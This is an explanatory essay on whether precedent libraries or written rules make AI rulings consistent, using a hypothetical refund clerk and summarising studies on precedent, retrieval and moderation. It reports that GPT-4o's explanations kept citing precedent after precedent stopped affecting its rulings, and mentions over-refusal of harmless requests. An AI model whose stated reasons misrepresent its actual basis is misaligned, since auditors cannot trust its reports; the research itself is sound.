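A fresh context keeps the hospital exception from influencing the work-trip ruling, but it also removes the burst-pipe ruling, which the next customer with a burst pipe could fairly expect the clerk to follow. A log can bring back the useful precedent, but only if the shop is selective about what it records and what the clerk reads.

Searching the log for similar cases could mislead the clerk. Tian and colleagues found that a correct exception misled small models most when it closely resembled the later case, and a search based on similarity will tend to retrieve those cases, possibly several at once. Putting the deciding fact first might help, as might showing the clerk a refusal alongside a similar refund, but no test on refund logs supports either.

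When the written rule clearly settles a claim, a fresh context without a log is safer, because earlier rulings can introduce mistakes and won't improve the decision. When a claim depends on a vague term, the clerk could start afresh and read only the confirmed entries on that term. If there are only a dozen of them, the shop can put them all in its shared instructions so that the clerk doesn't have to search for them.

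The shop can test the log by having the clerk rule on the same claims with and without it, then comparing both sets of rulings with the manager's own decisions. If the log makes the clerk's rulings agree more with each other but less with the manager's, it is preserving a mistake.

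## Do past cases or written rules make rulings more consistent?

A shop can guide its refund clerk from outside the session with a written policy or a library of decided cases. The policy might define "comparable emergency" as a sudden event that kept the customer from posting the item. The library would hold past claims with the manager's decision on each, and the clerk would see the few that most resemble the new claim. A library can also be a log of the clerk's own rulings, or it can consist entirely of decisions that people made.

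In *Case Repositories* (2023), Feng, Chen and colleagues proposed building libraries of cases for AI systems to complement developers' existing written principles. They collected 33 questions that people might ask an AI about the law, then asked 20 legal experts which facts affected how the AI should respond. When a mobile-game company asked about its legal strategy, for example, the experts wanted to know whether children played the games and whether advertisers also collected data. Under their proposal, a language model would then vary one such fact at a time to create new cases, and members of the public would judge which kinds of response were appropriate.

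The shop could vary the burst-pipe claim in the same way, by changing how sudden the damage was or how long the customer had to leave home. The manager's decisions on these variations would show at what point the ruling changes. Feng and colleagues describe the process but do not test whether it makes an AI's answers more consistent.

### How a system finds the nearest case

A large library won't fit in every prompt, so a program usually selects the cases most similar to the new one:

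1. An embedding model turns the text of each past case into a long list of numbers, called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. The same model turns the new claim into a vector.
3. The program compares the new vector with the stored ones, usually by cosine similarity: cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|). This is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
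4. The program takes the cases with the highest scores, perhaps five of them, and adds them to the clerk's context with their outcomes.

Suppose a nurse who was working extra shifts writes, "I was at the hospital for two weeks, so I couldn't post the coat." The library contains one case in which a patient who was "in hospital for two weeks" got a refund, and another in which an accountant who was busy with year-end work did not. The accountant's case is the better precedent, but the program will probably rank the patient's case first because its wording is closer. One decisive fact may barely change a vector that represents the whole text.

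### Does a precedent change the ruling?

Finding the right case helps only if it affects the ruling. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, tested this on GPT-4o by repeating Spamann and Klöhn's experiment on 31 U.S. federal judges and, later, 91 law students. The model, judges and students all decided an appeal based on a real war-crimes case. A senior officer had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the question was whether the prosecution had to prove that the officer specifically directed the support at the crimes.

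Some subjects read a real precedent that required no such proof, which favoured upholding the conviction, and the others read one that did, which favoured reversal. Neither precedent was strictly binding. The defendant also varied, in a way that had no bearing on the legal question. One version regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and the other publicly ridiculed the court. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations.

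The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction:

| Group | Precedent favoured conviction | Precedent favoured reversal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 76% |
| Law students | 92% | 60% |
| Federal judges | 65% | 86% |

The precedent clearly influenced GPT-4o and the students. The judges went against it, but there were so few judges that this could be chance. They were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant, while sympathy had no clear effect on GPT-4o.

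But GPT-4o upheld the conviction in about three quarters of the runs where the precedent favoured reversal. Posner and Saran suggest that it may tend to uphold lower courts, as appeal courts usually do. They also gave it only summaries of the precedent and the trial judgment, because the full texts were too long for its context window.

Posner and Saran repeated the test on six other models, each at two temperatures. The precedent had the expected effect in 11 of the 12 set-ups. The exception was GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0.7, which tended to rule against the precedent. At 1.0, the same model tended to rule with it.

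Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), gave GPT-5 a more routine question about which jurisdiction's law applies. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that the AI again followed the law, while human judges reached inconsistent outcomes. Posner and Saran don't conclude that the AI is the better judge. GPT-4o ruled much as students do, and experienced judges may have good reason to depart from a rule that leads to a bad result.

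### Citing a precedent without following it

GPT-4o mentioned precedent in 99% of its explanations, compared with 61% for the judges. Part of the gap is due to length, since the judges wrote 93 words on average and GPT-4o wrote 145.

Citing a precedent in an explanation is weak evidence that it affected the ruling. In another version of the experiment, Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. The choice of precedent then no longer had a clear effect on its rulings, but 89% of its explanations still cited precedent. The human judges' explanations were also misleading, since none mentioned sympathy even though it seems to have influenced their decisions.

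To find out whether the refund clerk follows the burst-pipe case, an auditor would therefore need to run a paired test, swapping that case for another and comparing the rulings, because counting citations would not show this.

### Knowing which differences matter

To distinguish a precedent, the clerk has to show that the two cases differ in a way that matters. Suppose the earlier customer with a burst pipe sent a plumber's invoice, and a new one instead sends a landlord's letter confirming the flood. The missing invoice hardly matters because the letter proves the same thing.

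Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested whether models can tell these differences apart. They generated pairs of trade-secret cases, with four factors per case, and gave the models a diagram showing which factors support which legal arguments. A difference was significant if it left a gap in an argument and nothing else in the new case could fill that gap.

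All six models listed the differences between the cases perfectly. When asked whether a lawyer could emphasise or downplay a particular difference, the five reasoning models were right 65% to 92% of the time. When asked to find all the significant differences in a pair, they were right only 11% to 34% of the time, though a single missing or extra factor made the whole answer wrong. The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

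The models also wrote more reasoning when they were wrong. On the question about one difference, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens for its wrong answers and 3,081 for its right ones. This may be because harder pairs take longer and produce more mistakes, but a long explanation from the clerk still doesn't guarantee that it has distinguished a case correctly.

### Rules and cases in content moderation

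In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared how accurately models moderated posts from the social network Bluesky when they used its written policy and when they used past moderation decisions. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that broke the rules) with recall (the share of rule-breaking posts that the model flagged).

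On 1,000 random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, scored 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with examples. Only about 27 of those posts broke the rules, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference. Gemma 4 missed fewer violations with examples than with the policy, but it wrongly flagged more posts. Its recall rose from 67% to 92%, while its precision fell from 42% to 31%.

Typical examples of each violation worked better than the past violations most similar to the new post. When given the similar ones, models flagged too many harmless posts, often as rude, probably because the prompt held ten violations for every label but only ten safe posts in total. A harmless post therefore appeared next to dozens of similar posts that Bluesky had labelled as violations. A refund library would cause the same problem if it contained mostly exceptions.

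Majumdar and colleagues found that, with written instructions, 95% to 96% of a model's decisions stayed the same when the researchers changed how much of the policy it saw. Many of the posts were plainly harmless, which makes it easier for decisions to stay the same. Different models also usually chose the same label, whether they were given written instructions or past cases. But two models can agree on every post and still treat similar posts differently, so these results don't show whether written instructions or past cases make a single model more consistent across cases.

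More policy text also left some terms vague. When Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 chose different labels, they tended to cite different parts of the policy. In disputes over whether a post was rude or acceptable, two human reviewers agreed on which decision was better only 40% of the time.

The examples also made Gemma 4 about 6.5 times slower and raised the cost of using Gemini 3.5 by a factor of 2.7, partly because many of them included images.

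### Adding cases to the rules

An operator can also use both written rules and past cases. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, gave two models every applicable rule, then added the five most similar past decisions. The models, Jev and Laya, choose from a list of answers instead of writing text. For each comment, they had to choose the rule it broke or "no rules broken". The table shows how often they were right.

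| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and cases | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| A wider range of Reddit communities | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's hate-speech policy | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

The cases helped Jev on every test, but they helped Laya much less and made Laya slightly worse on one test. Half the Reddit comments counted as compliant, so a model that always answered "no rules broken" would score 50% on the first two tests.

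For the same reason, a higher score does not always mean better moderation. On the wider Reddit test, Jev's accuracy rose to 58.3% when it was given the past cases without the rules. But it named the right rule for only 26.5% of violations, compared with 43.9% when it had both. Without the rules, it could choose only from those broken in the retrieved cases, so it often could not name the right one.

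Mazzoni and Failla measured accuracy, not consistency. They warn that retrieved cases can reproduce inconsistencies in past decisions. If two moderators ruled differently on the same joke, the next ruling may depend on which decision the search finds.

### When past cases vote

In these tests, a model still makes the decision after reading the cases. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) removed that step with a system called CaseLaw, which they tested on posts from the social network RedNote.

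A model first describes the new post in a fixed format that includes its topic, its main claim and the phrases most likely to break the rules. The system turns the description into a vector and finds the 16 nearest cases in a library of 40,000. Each case votes for its label only if its similarity to the new post is at least the case's own threshold, τ. Cases in which the harm is only implied get higher thresholds, so they vote only on very similar posts. The label with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks ties. If no case reaches its threshold, a person decides.

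For example, if nine of the 16 cases qualify, and six are labeled "low risk" and three "safe", the post is labeled "low risk". The votes are counted without a language model, so a model's reasoning can't change the result. Earlier rulings in the session can affect the vote only if the operator adds them to the library.

Lu and colleagues tested accuracy on posts about conflict between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four risk levels. They then revised the policy, which changed the labels of a fifth of the posts. With updated labels in the library, CaseLaw's average precision fell from 84.6% to 82.9%, while that of a language model that kept using the old examples fell from about 65% to 54%.

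This makes policy changes look easier than they are. If the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the 40,000 stored cases needed new labels, and people had to work out which ones. With a written rule, a manager can change the return limit from 30 to 45 days by editing one sentence, although the clerk may still misapply the rule.

To measure consistency, the researchers repeated the process five times. The vote has no randomness, but the description can vary from run to run. When three general-purpose models wrote the descriptions, the five nearest cases changed between runs for about 8% to 23% of posts. When a model trained for the task wrote them, the five nearest cases never changed.

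A separate test showed that this stability does not guarantee correct rulings. When the system compared raw posts without describing them first, its results were identical in all five runs, but only 66% of the posts it called safe were safe. With descriptions from the trained model, the results were just as stable, and 86% of the posts it called safe were safe. Raw posts can resemble each other in many ways that have nothing to do with the policy.

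Near-duplicate cases are another danger, since ten copies of one mistaken refund could outweigh three sound refusals. Lu and colleagues recommend keeping the cases distinct and including roughly equal numbers with each label.

### One rule at a time or all at once

Written rules can also produce inconsistent rulings, because a model may read a rule differently when other rules surround it. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested six models with 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's published specification for its models' behaviour. The models judged 500 conversations between users and AI systems, first against all the rules together and then against each rule in a separate call. If breaking any one rule counts as breaking the policy, the verdict on all the rules together should match the strictest of the separate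 verdicts.

In one conversation, an AI told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this reply broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it checked the reply against that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked the reply against all the rules together.

The verdicts conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when the set had two rules and 40% to 80% when it had 57. The models were almost always more lenient when given the rules together. Some of the increase may come from chance. If each separate check wrongly found a violation 1% of the time, 57 checks would produce at least one false alarm in 44% of conversations (1 − 0.99⁵⁷). But chance can't explain all of it, because the models' average verdicts on most rules also changed when the other rules were present.

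The lenient verdict could be right. Many of the largest changes involved style, where a rule to be concise may reasonably count for less when it appears alongside a rule to be thorough. But the models also became more lenient about rules that OpenAI ranks among the most important, such as staying within an agreed scope of action.

Liao and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Judging each rule first:** Requiring a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict reduced conflicts in three models but increased them in two.
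- **Training:** They rewarded Gemma 4 when its verdict on the whole set matched its earlier verdicts on the separate rules. Conflicts fell from 71% to 38% of conversations it had not seen in training.
- **Rewriting the rules:** An automated process produced versions that stated which rules took priority and listed exceptions. The two best versions resolved conflicts in 18% and 21% of conversations and created new ones in 4%.

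The training used the separate verdicts as its standard without establishing that they were correct. Liao and colleagues note that they could just as well have trained the separate verdicts to match the overall one. In the shop, separate verdicts would sometimes be plainly wrong. A clerk that saw only "refuse returns after 30 days" would turn away the hospital patient, so each rule has to stay with its exceptions.

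### Choosing what to write down

Customers can read written rules before they buy and point to them when they complain. The manager can also change the rules for every copy of the clerk at once. Past cases are better at settling vague terms such as "comparable emergency", but customers rarely see them and may not know which ones the clerk read. Two customers with nearly the same claim could also get different rulings if small differences in wording led the clerk to retrieve different cases.

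Customers can game both written rules and past cases. If the rule mentions a "sudden event", they can describe a planned one as sudden. If the clerk retrieves past cases by similarity, a customer who has seen a successful claim can copy its wording. Asking for the relevant facts in a fixed form would make copying less useful, although a customer could still lie.

Some methods combine the two. Lu, Mou and Wu (2026), in *CHAIRO*, trained a moderation model on rules that another model had inferred from groups of similar cases. Its F1 score was 89.2 out of 100, compared with 84.7 when the rules came from single cases. But before it rules, the trained model writes its own similar cases, which may never have been decided by anyone. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) found that training models on cases reduced refusals of harmless requests and generalised better than a fixed list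 of safety rules. Both results concern the quality of the rulings, and a model could improve in these ways and still treat some similar cases differently.

A small refund desk should probably start with a written rule and a few of the manager's own decisions on each vague term. These decisions should come in pairs, with one case that fits the term and one that doesn't, such as the burst pipe and the planned building work. If the clerk sees the same examples for every claim, a customer's wording can't affect which precedents the clerk sees.
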